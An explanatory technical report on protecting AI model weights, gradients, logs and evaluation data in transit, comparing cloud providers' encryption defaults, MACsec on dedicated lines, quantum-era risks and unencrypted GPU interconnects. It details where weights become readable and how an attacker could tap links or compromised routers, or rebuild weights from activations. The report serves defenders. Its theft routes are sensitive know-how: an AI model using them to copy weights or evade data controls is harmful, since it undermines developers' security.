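# Encryption in transit for AI model weights, logs and evaluation data

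## What AI developers send over networks and what encryption protects

Encryption in transit scrambles data while it crosses a network, so that only someone with the right key can read it. Web browsers use it whenever they open a secure site. Companies that build large AI models also depend on it. Unlike most companies, they send their whole product over their networks as a single set of files, perhaps a terabyte in all, and anyone who copies those files can run the model.

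Developers move a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, between buildings and send copies to the cloud providers that serve the model to customers. They also transmit training traffic, the text that customers send and receive, logs, and the tests that outsiders use to judge whether a model is dangerous. A wiretap would reveal much more on some links than on others, because the links carry different data and engineers encrypt only some of them.

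### What each kind of data is worth to an attacker

RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model, which they can then use without restrictions or monitoring. The thief still needs the architecture, which specifies how the weights fit together, but RAND notes that the structure of the weights may reveal it.

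A checkpoint is a snapshot of the weights that engineers save during training so that they can resume after a failure. A checkpoint from late in training is nearly as valuable as the finished model. RAND lists leftover checkpoints among the extra copies that go unguarded because people forget about them.

During training, GPUs exchange gradients and activations. A gradient is a set of corrections, one for each weight, and activations are the intermediate values a model computes as text passes through its layers. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates their sizes. A gradient's size is the number of weights times the bytes per value, so a small model with 128 million weights at 2 bytes each produces about 256 MB, which the GPUs must combine before every update. By the same formula, a model with a trillion weights produces 2 TB per update. The size of activations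 depends on the amount of text being processed and the width of the model. For example, 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens, with 768 two-byte values per token, take up about 50 MB.

It is less obvious how an attacker would use these. In principle, an attacker with an early checkpoint, every later gradient and the training settings could replay the updates to arrive at the final weights, but they would have to store terabytes at every step of the run. Waiting to intercept the weights themselves would be simpler, since Avesani and colleagues list model parameters among the data that GPUs exchange.

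Prompts and outputs expose customers' business. An attacker can also use outputs for distillation, which means training a new model to imitate an existing one's answers. Attackers usually collect these answers by querying the model many times, which the developer may notice. A listener on an unencrypted link would collect other people's questions and answers without needing an account that could look suspicious.

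Logs repeat much of this text and add error messages, the names of internal machines and, where engineers have been careless, passwords or access keys. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), a document from the internet's standards community, describes an old attack in which the attacker reads a password from network traffic and later logs in with it. Intercepting logs alone can therefore give an attacker a way to reach the weights.

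Evaluation data consists of test tasks and a model's results on them. A developer who obtains the tasks early can train on the answers, and the score then means little. A leak of safety test results may be worse, because they can show which dangerous tasks a model can do and which prompts got past its safeguards.

### The route of one model

Suppose a developer trains a model on several thousand GPUs in one building. The GPUs exchange gradients, activations and parameters over the cluster fabric, which combines NVLink (NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs) with a wider network. The wider network often uses RDMA, which lets one machine read another's memory directly. Periodically, the cluster writes a checkpoint over the storage link, which usually stays within the same building or campus.

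When training ends, the developer copies the weights to a second data centre over an inter-site link, typically optical fibre that the developer owns or leases. The developer also sends a copy to a cloud provider over a cloud link, which may be a private circuit or the public internet. The provider loads this copy onto the machines that process customers' requests. The weights should not travel beyond this inference site. Customers reach the model through an API, a connection that carries prompts in and outputs back. Outside evaluators commonly use an API too, and their link carries test tasks, transcripts and scores. Logs travel over separate links to monitoring services and contractors.

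### How two machines agree on a secret

Two machines that have never communicated must first agree on a shared key while someone may be listening. In the classic method, Diffie-Hellman key exchange, both start from two public numbers, g and p. One machine picks a secret number a and sends the remainder when gᵃ is divided by p. The other picks a secret number b and sends the remainder when gᵇ is divided by p. Each then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret and again takes the remainder after dividing by p. Both get the same result, the remainder of gᵃᵇ, which serves as the shared value. A listener sees both messages, but if p is large and well chosen, nobody knows a practical way to compute the shared value from them on an ordinary computer.

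The key exchange alone doesn't verify who is at the other end. An attacker in the middle could run one exchange with each side, then relay the traffic and read all of it. The machines therefore also prove their identities, usually with signed certificates. ALTS, the system that protects traffic between Google's own services, works this way. Google's *Encryption in transit*, last updated in April 2025, describes a handshake that combines an elliptic-curve exchange with a method meant to withstand quantum computers. The second method guards against an attacker who records traffic now and attacks the key exchange with a quantum computer years later.

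The machines derive a traffic key from the shared value. The sender uses this key to encrypt each piece of data and attaches a short tag computed from the data and the key. The receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the piece if the two tags differ. Barker, Dang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Guide to IPsec VPNs*, a manual from the US standards institute NIST, that older designs used separate keys for encrypting and checking, while authenticated encryption does both in one process with one key. Authenticated encryption can also cover "associated data", such as a packet header, which stays readable but which nobody can alter unnoticed.

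Confidentiality and integrity are separate properties. For example, IPsec, a common way of protecting internet traffic, has a setting called NULL encryption that checks every packet for tampering without encrypting it.

### Where the data becomes readable again

Network software works in layers, and each layer wraps the data from the layer above in its own container. Encryption at one layer hides the contents of that layer's container but not the information that lower layers add later. A developer's choice of layer therefore determines how far the protection reaches.

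| Method | What it encrypts | What a listener still sees | Where the data is readable again |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACsec (data link layer) | Each Ethernet frame between two directly connected devices | Hardware addresses, volume and timing | In the next device, at every hop |
| IPsec (network layer) | Packets between two hosts or gateways | Addresses of the two ends, packet sizes | At the receiving gateway or host |
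| TLS (transport layer) | One connection between two programs | Network addresses and ports, volume | In the receiving program, or in a proxy in front of it |

MACsec suits a fibre between two buildings because it protects everything on that fibre without changes to any application. It is a poor fit for the internet because, as Barker and colleagues point out about data link encryption in general, an internet connection is a chain of physical links, and protecting it this way would require the cooperation of many parties. IPsec can protect traffic across the whole chain, but when it ends at a gateway, the traffic continues unencrypted to the machine behind it. TLS extends furthest of the three, but it often ends before the traffic reaches the application. On Google's cloud, the company's front-end servers end the customer's TLS connection, and the customer has to enable encryption from the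 load balancer to the virtual machine that runs the application.

Engineers can combine these methods, or encrypt the file itself before sending it. Rescorla and Korver call the latter object security, as opposed to channel security. In their email example, a message sent over TLS is readable on every mail server along the way, but a message encrypted by the sender stays unreadable until the recipient decrypts it. An encrypted checkpoint likewise stays encrypted in intermediate storage, though the inference site must decrypt it to run the model.

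### Three meanings of "protected"

A provider may encrypt traffic by default, offer encryption that the customer must turn on, or send traffic unencrypted inside a building it guards. Marketing tends to blur these distinctions, and Google's documents show how close the three can be.

Google automatically encrypts traffic between a customer's virtual machines when they use private internal addresses. If the machines use external addresses, the customer must set up encryption instead. This applies even to some traffic that never leaves Google's production network, such as a connection by external address to a database that Google manages. An engineer can therefore lose the automatic encryption by choosing an external address, without realising that the choice affects security. Customers must also opt in to IPsec and MACsec on circuits from their own data centres.

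The older approach is to rely on physical security to protect traffic inside a building. Google (2017) described ALTS as a system that always checked the integrity of traffic but encrypted it automatically only when it left a physical boundary under Google's control. Inside the boundary, encryption was optional, and some traffic went unencrypted because strong security measures were already in place, according to Dark Reading's *Google Sheds Light on Data Encryption Practices*. A version of Google's *Encryption in transit* for its Distributed Cloud product defines the boundary as the barrier around a space where Google can ensure rigorous security. By April 2025, the company described encrypting traffic within its data centres as well as between them. It treated the direct connections among AI chips as separate from the networks in this description, so it is unclear whether those connections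 are encrypted.

Guarding the building is a defence against wiretapping, since a wiretapper has to get in. But Rescorla and Korver gave three reasons for distrusting what they called the walled garden: protocols designed for closed networks end up on open ones, networks that look disconnected are sometimes connected, and insiders already have access.

### What encryption stops

In passive interception, the attacker copies traffic from a link without altering it or breaking into either end. Encryption with a sound key exchange defeats this almost completely, but the attacker can still count and measure the encrypted packets. IPsec can pad them and send dummy packets to obscure the pattern, but a one-terabyte burst between two data centres is still hard to disguise.

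An active attacker changes, inserts or replays messages, or impersonates one side. The integrity tag exposes changes, replay protection rejects repeated packets, and certificates prevent impersonation if the other side checks them. The attacker can still cut the connection. If two machines start unencrypted and then negotiate encryption, an attacker who interferes with the negotiation may keep the connection unencrypted. A system that continues without encryption and gives no warning is said to fail open.

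Encryption in transit does not protect against endpoint compromise. An endpoint is a machine where traffic starts or ends, and the data there has to be readable for anyone to use it. Rescorla and Korver explicitly assumed in their account of internet security that the attacker controls the channel almost entirely but the end systems are not compromised. Arkko argued in a later draft memo that designers must also consider compromised or malicious endpoints. That correction seems right for AI weights, because eavesdropping and wiretaps make up only one of the 38 ways to steal weights that RAND catalogued, and most of the others go through machines, suppliers or people.

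### A terabyte on a fast link and on a slow one

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up about 1 TB. Transferring it takes 80 seconds at 100 Gbit/s and about 22 hours at 100 Mbit/s, assuming no other traffic and no overhead. Real transfers are slower than users might expect. *Gleam* (2026), which describes a system for sharing GPUs over a local network, reports that weights for models of 7 and 8 billion parameters took about 2 seconds to load into a local GPU and about 150 seconds over a 1,000 Mbit/s network.

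A passive listener gets only what somebody chooses to send. Developers send whole models over fast links, so a tap on the cluster fabric, the storage link, the inter-site link or the cloud link could capture a whole model, within minutes if the traffic is unencrypted. Few engineers would send a terabyte over an office connection or a contractor's line, so a tap there would mainly expose text. At four bytes per token, a 100 Mbit/s link carries about three million tokens per second, and a full set of evaluation tasks could pass in under a second.

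This division does not hold for every model size. A model with 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each is 16 GB and takes about 21 minutes to send over the slow link.

An intruder who already controls an endpoint can also choose what to send, and a 22-hour transfer is short enough to be practical. Encrypting the link does not stop this theft and may hide it from the owner's monitoring. A cap on outgoing data does limit it. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) argues that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, no attacker can have taken more than 10 GB. Because text compresses much better than weights, a defender can set the cap low and still let the model's answers through. With a cap of 10 GB a day, stealing the trillion-parameter model would take 100 days.

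## Links between data centres and into cloud providers

The best-known case of tapping links between data centres is MUSCULAR, an operation the US National Security Agency (NSA) ran with its British counterpart, GCHQ. *NSA Infiltrates Links to Yahoo, Google Data Centers Worldwide, Snowden Documents Say* (Gellman and Soltani, 30 October 2013) reported that the NSA had broken into the private links that connected Google's and Yahoo's data centres around the world. It drew on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, and on interviews with officials. According to an internal NSA accounting described in IEEE Spectrum's *NSA Intercepts Links to Google, Yahoo Data Centers*, the operation collected more than 181 million records from the two companies' networks in 30 days. The records included text, audio and video, as well as metadata showing who had sent or received emails.

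A sketch on one NSA slide showed the public internet meeting Google's internal cloud at Google's front-end servers, which ended the encrypted connection from the user's browser. Behind those servers, data travelled between Google's sites unencrypted, so the agencies could collect it without breaking into a server.

The companies had trusted these links because they were private. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Secretly Breaking Into Google, Yahoo Data Links* (2013) reported that Google's chief legal officer said the company was outraged that the government had intercepted data "from our private fiber networks". A private fibre carries no strangers' traffic, but a wiretapper can still reach the cable anywhere between the guarded buildings at its ends. Google later conceded that it could not physically protect its long-distance fibre as well as its buildings, and said it encrypted that traffic for this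 reason.

The automatic encryption that Google described in December 2017 covered links between data centres. A Google employee told Dark Reading that the company considered its wide-area network "only semi-trusted". Yahoo's chief executive, Marissa Mayer, announced in November 2013 that Yahoo would encrypt traffic between its data centres by the end of March 2014.

An AI developer that copies weights between two sites over leased fibre has the same problem Google had in 2013.

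### Provider defaults on four kinds of link

Cloud providers group their data centres into regions, each covering one geographical area. AWS calls the separate sites within a region availability zones. The table compares three large providers with CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in GPUs. Their documents date from April 2025, for Google's internal network, to October 2026, for CoreWeave's dedicated lines.

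| Link | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft Azure | CoreWeave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between data centres | On, at the physical layer | On, with ALTS or PSP | On, with MACsec | Not stated |
| Between regions | On, at the physical layer, with a second layer for peered private networks | On, with ALTS or PSP | On, with MACsec | Not stated |
| Between virtual machines | On for listed machine types | On for internal addresses | Off, but available for listed machine types | TLS between services; no encryption of the network itself described |
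| Customer's dedicated line | Off; MACsec or IPsec available | Off; MACsec or IPsec available | Off; MACsec or IPsec available | MACsec available on physical lines only |

The three large providers all automatically encrypt traffic between their own sites. AWS does this at the physical layer, where equipment on the line encrypts everything before it leaves a secured building. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* describes this protection for the whole network that joins its data centres and regions. Customers can connect, or "peer", their virtual private clouds (private networks inside AWS) across regions. That traffic gets a second layer of encryption when it leaves the region, according to AWS's *Data protection in Amazon EC2* (July 2026 copy).

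Microsoft uses MACsec between network devices, and its *Encryption overview* gives wiretapping as one reason. Another is that the hardware can encrypt at the full speed of the line, without the performance overhead of IPsec. Google encrypts at a higher layer with PSP, a protocol that gives each connection its own key and lets the network card do the encryption. When a network card can't do this, Google uses ALTS to encrypt the traffic in software.

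In all three cases the provider holds the keys. The customer has no setting to check and has to rely on the provider's statements and audits.

CoreWeave does not say in its July 2026 security overview whether it encrypts the links between its data centres. According to the overview, it separates customers with VXLAN, which wraps each packet in a label showing which private network it belongs to, and VXLAN lets clusters expand across data centres. The label keeps customers' traffic apart but does not stop a wiretapper from reading the contents. CoreWeave also describes using TLS between services. Sovereign Cloud Stack's *Node to node encryption* quotes an internet standard for Geneve, a similar wrapping method, under which operators should encrypt wrapped traffic that leaves their security domain. A developer that plans to move weights between CoreWeave regions should ask CoreWeave to state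 in writing whether it encrypts those links.

Lambda, another GPU cloud, says explicitly that data on its Private Cloud travels unencrypted between the GPU machines and persistent storage. It says it does this for storage performance and relies on physical isolation and controlled access to the building. Checkpoints therefore cross the storage link unencrypted unless the customer encrypts each file first, which Lambda suggests for customers with stricter requirements. Lambda's *Superclusters* (2025) describes the same default. Lambda offers optional armour for cables that leave a customer's cage.

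### Machine types that lose the protection

Encryption between sites ends at each site, so traffic between two virtual machines in the same region needs separate protection. On AWS, hardware called Nitro encrypts this traffic with 256-bit keys, which AWS says does not affect network performance. Both machines must be of a listed type, in the same region, and in the same or peered private networks. The list covers most machines that an AI developer would rent today, including the P4d, P5 and P6 families with NVIDIA GPUs and the Trn1 and Trn2 families with Amazon's own chips. The older P3dn is also listed, but the plain P3 is not.

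The automatic encryption between two machines does not apply if their traffic passes through a load balancer or a transit gateway (a hub that joins several private networks). Inference services often put a load balancer in front of their machines, so prompts and outputs could travel without this layer of encryption even when every GPU machine supports it.

Google's rule, described earlier, depends on addresses instead of machine types. The two host computers agree on a session key over a channel that ALTS protects, and they replace the key periodically. Google runs this system and holds the keys. Google Cloud's *Encrypt your data in-transit in GKE with user-managed encryption keys* describes an alternative for customers of its Kubernetes service, which manages groups of machines that run packaged applications. These customers can encrypt traffic between machines with keys that Google's underlying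 infrastructure cannot access. They then lose some tools that depend on inspecting packets, including packet mirroring and certain firewall rules.

Azure has the largest gap for AI work. Customers have to turn on virtual network encryption, and Microsoft's *Virtual network encryption overview* lists no machines from the N series, Azure's GPU line, among those that support it. When a supported machine sends data to an unsupported one, the traffic is unencrypted. Customers cannot tell Azure to block it, because the only enforcement setting available is AllowUnencrypted. Microsoft says a setting that drops unencrypted traffic will come later.

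Microsoft warns that turning on Azure Virtual Network encryption breaks communication with the customer's own site if the virtual network contains a gateway for ExpressRoute, Azure's dedicated private line. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions for Azure Virtual Network encryption*, in a May 2026 copy for its Chinese cloud, adds that the hardware does not encrypt fragmented packets and advises customers to limit packets to 1,500 bytes. An older version for the global cloud has the same warning.

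Azure still encrypts this traffic with MACsec when it moves between data centres. The traffic remains exposed inside a building, where different rules apply to the high-speed RDMA networks that connect GPUs.

### Finding and blocking unencrypted traffic

Because encryption depends on so many conditions, an engineer can easily believe a connection is encrypted when it isn't. AWS addresses this with VPC encryption controls, which were free until 1 March 2026. In monitor mode, they add a code to the log entry for each network flow. A 0 means the traffic was unencrypted, 1 means Nitro encrypted it, 2 means TLS did, and 3 means both did. A dash means AWS has no information.

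AWS's *Introducing VPC encryption controls* describes a test in which two client machines repeatedly requested an ordinary unencrypted page from a web server. Traffic from the m7g.medium client, which has hardware encryption, appeared in the log with code 1, and traffic from the t4g.medium client, which does not, appeared with code 0. The application behaved identically in both cases, so its own code would not have shown the difference.

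Enforce mode drops unencrypted traffic. A customer with an existing network must first run monitor mode and replace or fix every resource that allows plaintext. The customer can exclude some resources, such as internet gateways, because traffic through them leaves AWS's network. The customer has to enable encryption separately on any transit gateway. These controls cover traffic within one region, so the customer still needs to check that the line bringing data into the cloud is encrypted.

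Azure customers can use flow logs to confirm that a connection is encrypted, but without a mode that blocks unencrypted traffic, they will learn of a failure only after data has crossed the network.

### Dedicated lines still need encryption turned on

Customers that move a lot of data often rent a private circuit into the cloud. AWS sells these circuits as Direct Connect, Google as Cloud Interconnect, and Microsoft as ExpressRoute. CoreWeave's *About Direct Connect* recommends such a circuit for large transfers such as "frequent checkpoint syncs", which carry model weights.

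AWS, Microsoft and Google do not encrypt private connections into their clouds by default. AWS says so in a July 2026 copy of its documentation, and Microsoft does in a January 2026 copy of its own. Microsoft's *Define network encryption requirements* still described private ExpressRoute connections as unencrypted in June 2026. On Google's service, the customer must create keys, configure a router and then enable MACsec, according to an August 2026 copy of Google Cloud's *MACsec for Cloud Interconnect overview*.

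Google describes all its 100 and 400 Gbit/s connections as "MACsec capable by default", which means that customers can turn encryption on, not that it is already on.

Cloud providers leave so much to the customer because they control only one end of the line. AWS and Google charge nothing extra for MACsec, but the customer has to supply a router that supports it and keep the router's keys matched with the provider's. A mistake cuts the connection, and many customers would notice an outage much sooner than missing encryption.

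Before AWS introduced MACsec in March 2021, customers that wanted to encrypt a multi-gigabit line had to combine several IPsec tunnels, because a single tunnel was too slow (AWS, 2021).

MACsec is also unavailable on many cheaper lines. AWS doesn't support it on hosted connections, which customers rent through a partner, and Microsoft doesn't support it on circuits from an ExpressRoute provider. Tata Communications' *MACsec encryption* explains that MACsec needs one key relationship for each physical link, but a hosted connection is a slice of a line that several customers share. With Google's Partner Interconnect, MACsec runs between Google and the partner, so the customer has to protect the rest of the route.

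CoreWeave's virtual lines have the same limitation, yet the company says they allow secure data transfer because they bypass the public internet. The same reasoning failed for Google in 2013. Customers can request authentication for the routing messages on these lines, which determine where traffic goes, but they need IPsec or TLS to protect the data itself.

The providers also differ on what happens when MACsec fails. If the keys do not match, Azure cuts the connection. Google drops all traffic by default, but Google Cloud's *Enable MACsec* describes an option, failOpen, that sends it unencrypted instead. AWS starts new connections in should_encrypt mode, which falls back to plaintext if the two routers cannot agree on a key. The customer can select must_encrypt, which stops the traffic instead.

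Even a connection set to must_encrypt can lose that setting without the customer choosing to change it. According to AWS's *MAC Security in Direct Connect*, in a copy from August 2026, if someone schedules the deletion of a working connection's stored key, AWS emails the connection's owner, waits 30 days and then detaches the key. If that was the last key, AWS switches the connection from must_encrypt to should_encrypt to prevent sudden packet loss. This makes sense if a company cannot tolerate an outage, but it is a poor choice for sending unreleased weights. A developer can guard against it by setting its own router to refuse unencrypted frames.

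### MACsec frame by frame

On a dedicated line, MACsec works in five steps:

1. The customer creates a long-term key, called the connectivity association key (CAK), and a name for it. AWS requires a key of 256 bits. The customer installs it on its own router and gives the provider a copy.
2. The routers at the two ends prove to each other that they hold the CAK, then use it to set up a session key, the secure association key (SAK).
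3. For each frame, the sending router takes the next packet number and encrypts the contents with the SAK and that number. It adds a 16-byte tag, which identifies the sender and helps the receiver work out the packet number, and a 16-byte integrity check.
4. The receiving router rejects the frame if its number is too old or the integrity check fails. Otherwise, it decrypts the frame and forwards it.
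5. The routers replace the SAK at intervals. Google's setting is 28,800 seconds, or eight hours.

The packet number must never repeat under the same SAK. If it did, an eavesdropper could combine the two encrypted frames to cancel out the encryption and obtain the difference between their contents. The original standard allowed 2³² numbers, about 4.3 billion. A 400 Gbit/s line carrying 1,500-byte frames sends about 33 million frames a second and would use them all in just over two minutes. AWS therefore requires extended numbering on its 100 and 400 Gbit/s lines, which raises the limit to 2⁶⁴, enough for about 17,500 years at the same rate.

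The overhead is the 32 added bytes divided by the size of the frame:

- 32 ÷ 1,500 ≈ 2.1%
- 32 ÷ 9,000 ≈ 0.36%

MACsec's bandwidth overhead is a weak argument for sending a model unencrypted. The one-terabyte model from the previous section would fill about 667 million frames of 1,500 bytes. MACsec would add 21 GB, which would lengthen an 80-second transfer at 100 Gbit/s by 1.7 seconds. With 9,000-byte frames, the delay falls to about 0.3 seconds. The overhead reaches 50% on 64-byte frames, but nobody sends weights in frames that small.

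### Why the traffic is readable along the way

Because MACsec protects only one hop at a time, anyone who controls a device along the route can read everything that passes through it.

If a developer sends weights from its own building to a GPU machine on AWS over a dedicated line with MACsec, the MACsec encryption ends at AWS's device in the Direct Connect location. AWS then encrypts the data at the physical layer for the trip to its region, where it is decrypted again. Nitro's automatic encryption doesn't cover the last stretch to the GPU machine, because it applies only to traffic between two AWS virtual machines. A thief who tapped the long-distance fibre would get nothing useful, but one who compromised a router at either decryption point could copy the whole model. The Salt Typhoon intrusions into telecom companies showed that routers are realistic targets.

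The developer can close these gaps by running IPsec or TLS inside the MACsec connection. Microsoft lets customers use MACsec and IPsec together, and Google recommends combining MACsec with IPsec and TLS. The inner connection protects data only as far as its endpoint. Lambda, for example, ends a customer's IPsec tunnel at the firewall on the edge of the cluster, and storage traffic behind the firewall is unencrypted.

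Encrypting the weights file itself protects the weights in transit but not on the machine that runs the model. There, the cloud provider could in principle copy them from memory unless the developer uses confidential computing, which keeps data unreadable to the machine's operator during processing.

### Training across several sites

So far, model weights have crossed long-distance links only occasionally, when a developer copies a finished model or a checkpoint. If one training run spans several data centres, the links carry information about the weights throughout the run. Meta's *10x Backbone* (2025) describes new designs for the company's long-distance network, and Meta is using some of the same principles to extend AI clusters across multiple data centres. KT, a South Korean telecom company, sells 800 Gbit/s lines to connect AI data centres, according to IEEE ComSoc's *KT's 800 Gbps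 "AI-Dedicated Lines" for AI Data-Center Interconnects*. KT says it can provide a second path in case a cable fails, but this also adds another cable that a wiretapper could tap.

At 800 Gbit/s, one site would take 20 seconds to send the 2 TB gradient of a trillion-weight model. A training run of 100,000 updates would send 200,000 TB, which even an intelligence agency would have some difficulty storing.

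Developers can make the link much cheaper to run by training each site separately for many steps and then sharing only the total change in its weights. If the sites exchange changes every 500 steps, the same run needs 200 exchanges, and each site sends 400 TB in all. This also makes the traffic more attractive to record, because an attacker replaying the run, as described earlier, would need only 200 sets of changes from each site instead of 100,000. An attacker may have an even easier opportunity when a site joins late or recovers from a failure, because that site needs a complete copy of the current weights.

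If the sites belong to a large cloud provider, the defaults above should cover these links. A developer that leases fibre directly has to install encryption itself.

### Recording traffic to decrypt it later

An attacker who records encrypted traffic today may be able to decrypt it in twenty years. A powerful enough quantum computer could recover one side's secret number from a recorded Diffie-Hellman exchange, and the attacker could then derive the traffic key and decrypt the rest of the recording. Ciphers such as AES, which encrypt the data itself, are much less vulnerable, so defending against this attack mostly means replacing the key exchange.

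The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a test for deciding when to replace encryption that a quantum computer could break. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years needed to replace the old encryption, and *z* the years until an attacker has a quantum computer able to break it. If *x* + *y* > *z*, some data is already in danger. For instance, if the computer arrives in 12 years and the replacement takes 3, anything that must stay secret for more than 9 years is at risk. Nobody knows *z*, so a careful developer would use a low estimate.

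Logs probably have a larger *x* than weights, because a customer's medical questions or legal problems can stay sensitive long after the model is retired. Passwords in a log are an exception, since they are worthless once somebody changes them. A leading model loses commercial value as better ones appear, and a thief who has to wait ten years for its weights may find that free models have overtaken it. The weights would still be sensitive if the model had dangerous abilities that remained rare for that long. Keeping test tasks secret loses most of its value when evaluators stop using them.

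A slower line that carries only logs is also cheap to record in full for years. A fully used 800 Gbit/s line is more expensive to record because it produces 8,640 TB a day, and encryption prevents an attacker from reading which part is the model, though a large burst may be a clue.

Deployment of post-quantum key exchange is uneven, and Google has publicly documented the most progress. Its ALTS protocol supports a handshake that combines a conventional key exchange with ML-KEM, a quantum-resistant method approved by NIST, so an attacker would have to break both. Because ALTS also protects the channel over which Google's hosts agree on session keys, this protection can extend to traffic between customers' virtual machines.

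For dedicated lines with MACsec, AWS supports only long-term keys that the customer installs in advance, so the routers perform no Diffie-Hellman exchange that a quantum computer could attack. The weak point comes earlier, when the customer sends the connectivity association key (CAK) to AWS over the internet. An attacker who recorded that TLS connection could one day use a quantum computer to extract the CAK, then recover the session keys and decrypt recorded traffic from the line. AWS's August 2026 text for its European cloud recommends TLS 1.3 with ML-KEM for sending the CAK. An April 2026 copy of *MAC Security in Direct Connect* for the main cloud did not include this advice.

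A stolen CAK would have the same effect without a quantum computer. AWS leaves it to customers to replace these keys and allows up to three at a time, so customers can change them without interrupting the connection. Replacing keys regularly limits how much recorded traffic a single stolen key can expose, provided both sides delete the old ones.

Microsoft's overview lists RSA and elliptic-curve keys for customers' TLS connections and does not mention a post-quantum alternative. A large quantum computer could break both types of key. The overview also does not explain how Azure distributes the MACsec keys for the links between its data centres, and AWS does not explain how it handles the keys for its physical-layer encryption. If these two systems use keys installed in advance, they may already be fairly safe from a future quantum computer, but customers cannot confirm this from the public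 documents.

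## Traffic between GPUs inside a cluster

The large cloud providers automatically encrypt traffic between their data centres, but GPUs within a cluster usually exchange data unencrypted. Common training and serving software sends plaintext, and so does InfiniBand, a specialised network found in many AI clusters. Operators instead rely on controlling which machines can join the network and which of them can communicate. This isolation keeps other customers out but does not stop someone who can copy the signal from a cable or a switch.

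### What GPUs send each other

An eavesdropper could learn different things from this traffic depending on how engineers divide the work among GPUs. In data parallelism, every GPU holds a full copy of the model and processes different text, and the GPUs combine their gradients before each update. In pipeline parallelism, each GPU holds a few consecutive layers and passes its activations to the next GPU. In tensor parallelism, several GPUs share the calculations inside each layer and must combine their partial results before continuing.

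Data, pipeline and tensor parallelism send very different amounts of data between GPUs. In Avesani and colleagues' example of a small model, data parallelism combines the 256 MB gradient once per update. Pipeline parallelism sends about 100 MB between neighbouring GPUs for each batch of 32 sequences, half of it forwards and half backwards. Tensor parallelism combines about 50 MB four times in every layer, which comes to 2.4 GB per batch for a model with 12 layers. Each update takes 16 such batches, so tensor parallelism combines about 39 GB per update, roughly 150 times the size of the gradient. Engineers therefore tend to keep tensor parallelism on the fastest links and use the slower network between servers for the rest.

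None of these methods has to send the weights. However, large models need so much memory that engineers often shard the weights as well, which means each GPU stores only a share of each layer. Before a GPU computes a layer, it collects the missing shares from the others, and it discards them afterwards. In the simplest version, every server receives almost the whole model on each pass through the layers. A trillion weights at 16 bits each take up 2 TB, which a server with eight 400 Gbit/s connections could receive in five seconds. An attacker who recorded all eight connections during one pass would have nearly all of the model, although a tap on just one would capture only a part.

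Activations can also reveal weights, though less directly. Suppose a layer only multiplied its input by a square matrix *W*. An attacker could record as many independent inputs as the layer is wide, put them side by side in a matrix *X* and the matching outputs in *Y*, and compute *W* = *YX*⁻¹. A layer 768 values wide would need 768 independent inputs, and a single sequence of 1,024 tokens might supply them. Real layers include non-linear steps and rounding, so the attacker would have to train a copy on the recorded inputs and outputs until it behaved the same way. This would be a form of distillation with much better data than an API provides, because the attacker would see the model's intermediate steps as well as its answers.

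When a model is serving customers, its weights normally stay in GPU memory after loading, and the GPUs mostly exchange activations. Some operators use separate machines to process the prompt ("prefill") and generate the answer ("decode"). The prefill machine then has to send the decode machine its KV cache, the intermediate values that a model keeps for every token so far. Someone who already had the weights could probably reconstruct the customer's text from the cache. Weights can cross the network repeatedly during reinforcement learning, when the training machines send each new version of the model to the machines that generate its practice answers.

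### One transfer, link by link

Oracle, which rents out large GPU clusters, separates the connections in its machines into three networks. The front-end network leads to storage and the internet, the back-end network joins the servers, and the accelerator interconnect joins GPUs within one server or a few. A share of the weights could take the following route from one GPU to another:

1. If NVLink joins the two GPUs, the first writes directly into the second's memory. On NVIDIA's H100 this link carries up to 900 GB/s.
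2. If the second GPU is in another server, the data first crosses PCIe, the standard connection between the parts of a computer, at up to about 128 GB/s. With a feature called GPUDirect RDMA, the network card reads the GPU's memory itself, without a detour through the main processor.
3. The network card cuts the data into packets, adds headers and sends them down an InfiniBand or Ethernet cable.
4. One or more switches read the headers and forward the packets.
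5. The receiving card checks the headers and writes the contents into the second GPU's memory over PCIe.

By default, ordinary inference leaves prompts, generated text, KV caches and weights, among other data, in plaintext on the interconnect and in the server's memory, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026).

| Link | What crosses it | Encryption of the contents |
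|---|---|---|
| NVLink | Activations, gradients and sharded weights | Off; available on Blackwell GPUs with confidential computing |
| PCIe | Weights when a GPU loads a model, and everything bound for the network | Off; available with confidential computing |
| InfiniBand | Gradients, activations, sharded weights, KV caches | None described in NVIDIA's security guide |
| RDMA over Ethernet | The same as InfiniBand | Possible, but the operator has to arrange it |

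A thief would usually have to open a server or rack to tap PCIe or NVLink. Network cables are easier to reach because they run between racks and switches, often across a whole hall. An administrator may be able to intercept traffic without touching a cable, since many switches can copy one port's traffic to another for diagnosis.

### InfiniBand keys don't encrypt anything

In its InfiniBand security guide, NVIDIA explains that InfiniBand's management, partition, memory and queue keys are "not involved in cryptographic operations but rather serve as access tokens". In *InfiniBand Multilayered Security Protects Data Centers and AI Workloads*, the company gives speed as the reason, noting that encrypting every byte can slow a network down.

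A partition key is a 16-bit number in the header of each packet. Fifteen bits identify the partition, a group of machines that may communicate, and the remaining bit marks the sender as a full or limited member. Full members can communicate with everyone in the partition, but limited members cannot communicate with each other. A program called the subnet manager assigns machines to partitions and writes the permitted keys into tables on the network cards and switches. The hardware drops any packet whose key isn't in the table.

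Oracle uses partitions to separate customers. Each rented machine is a full member of its customer's partition and a limited member of a default partition that includes the subnet manager. It can therefore reach the same customer's other machines and the subnet manager, but not another customer's machines. Oracle enforces this rule on both the network card and the switch.

RDMA gives one machine direct access to another's memory, so the hardware uses memory keys to limit which parts it can reach. A machine that opens a region of its memory to a partner gives the partner a remote key, which the partner includes in its requests. The receiving network card drops any request whose key doesn't belong to that connection. According to NVIDIA, this check is built into the card's silicon, and even an attacker with full control of the server cannot turn it off.

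These controls prevent a rented server from joining another customer's partition or reading memory without permission. InfiniBand switches also send each packet only towards its destination, whereas an Ethernet switch may send a packet out of several ports when it doesn't recognise the address. One customer therefore cannot intercept another's gradients just by listening to network traffic.

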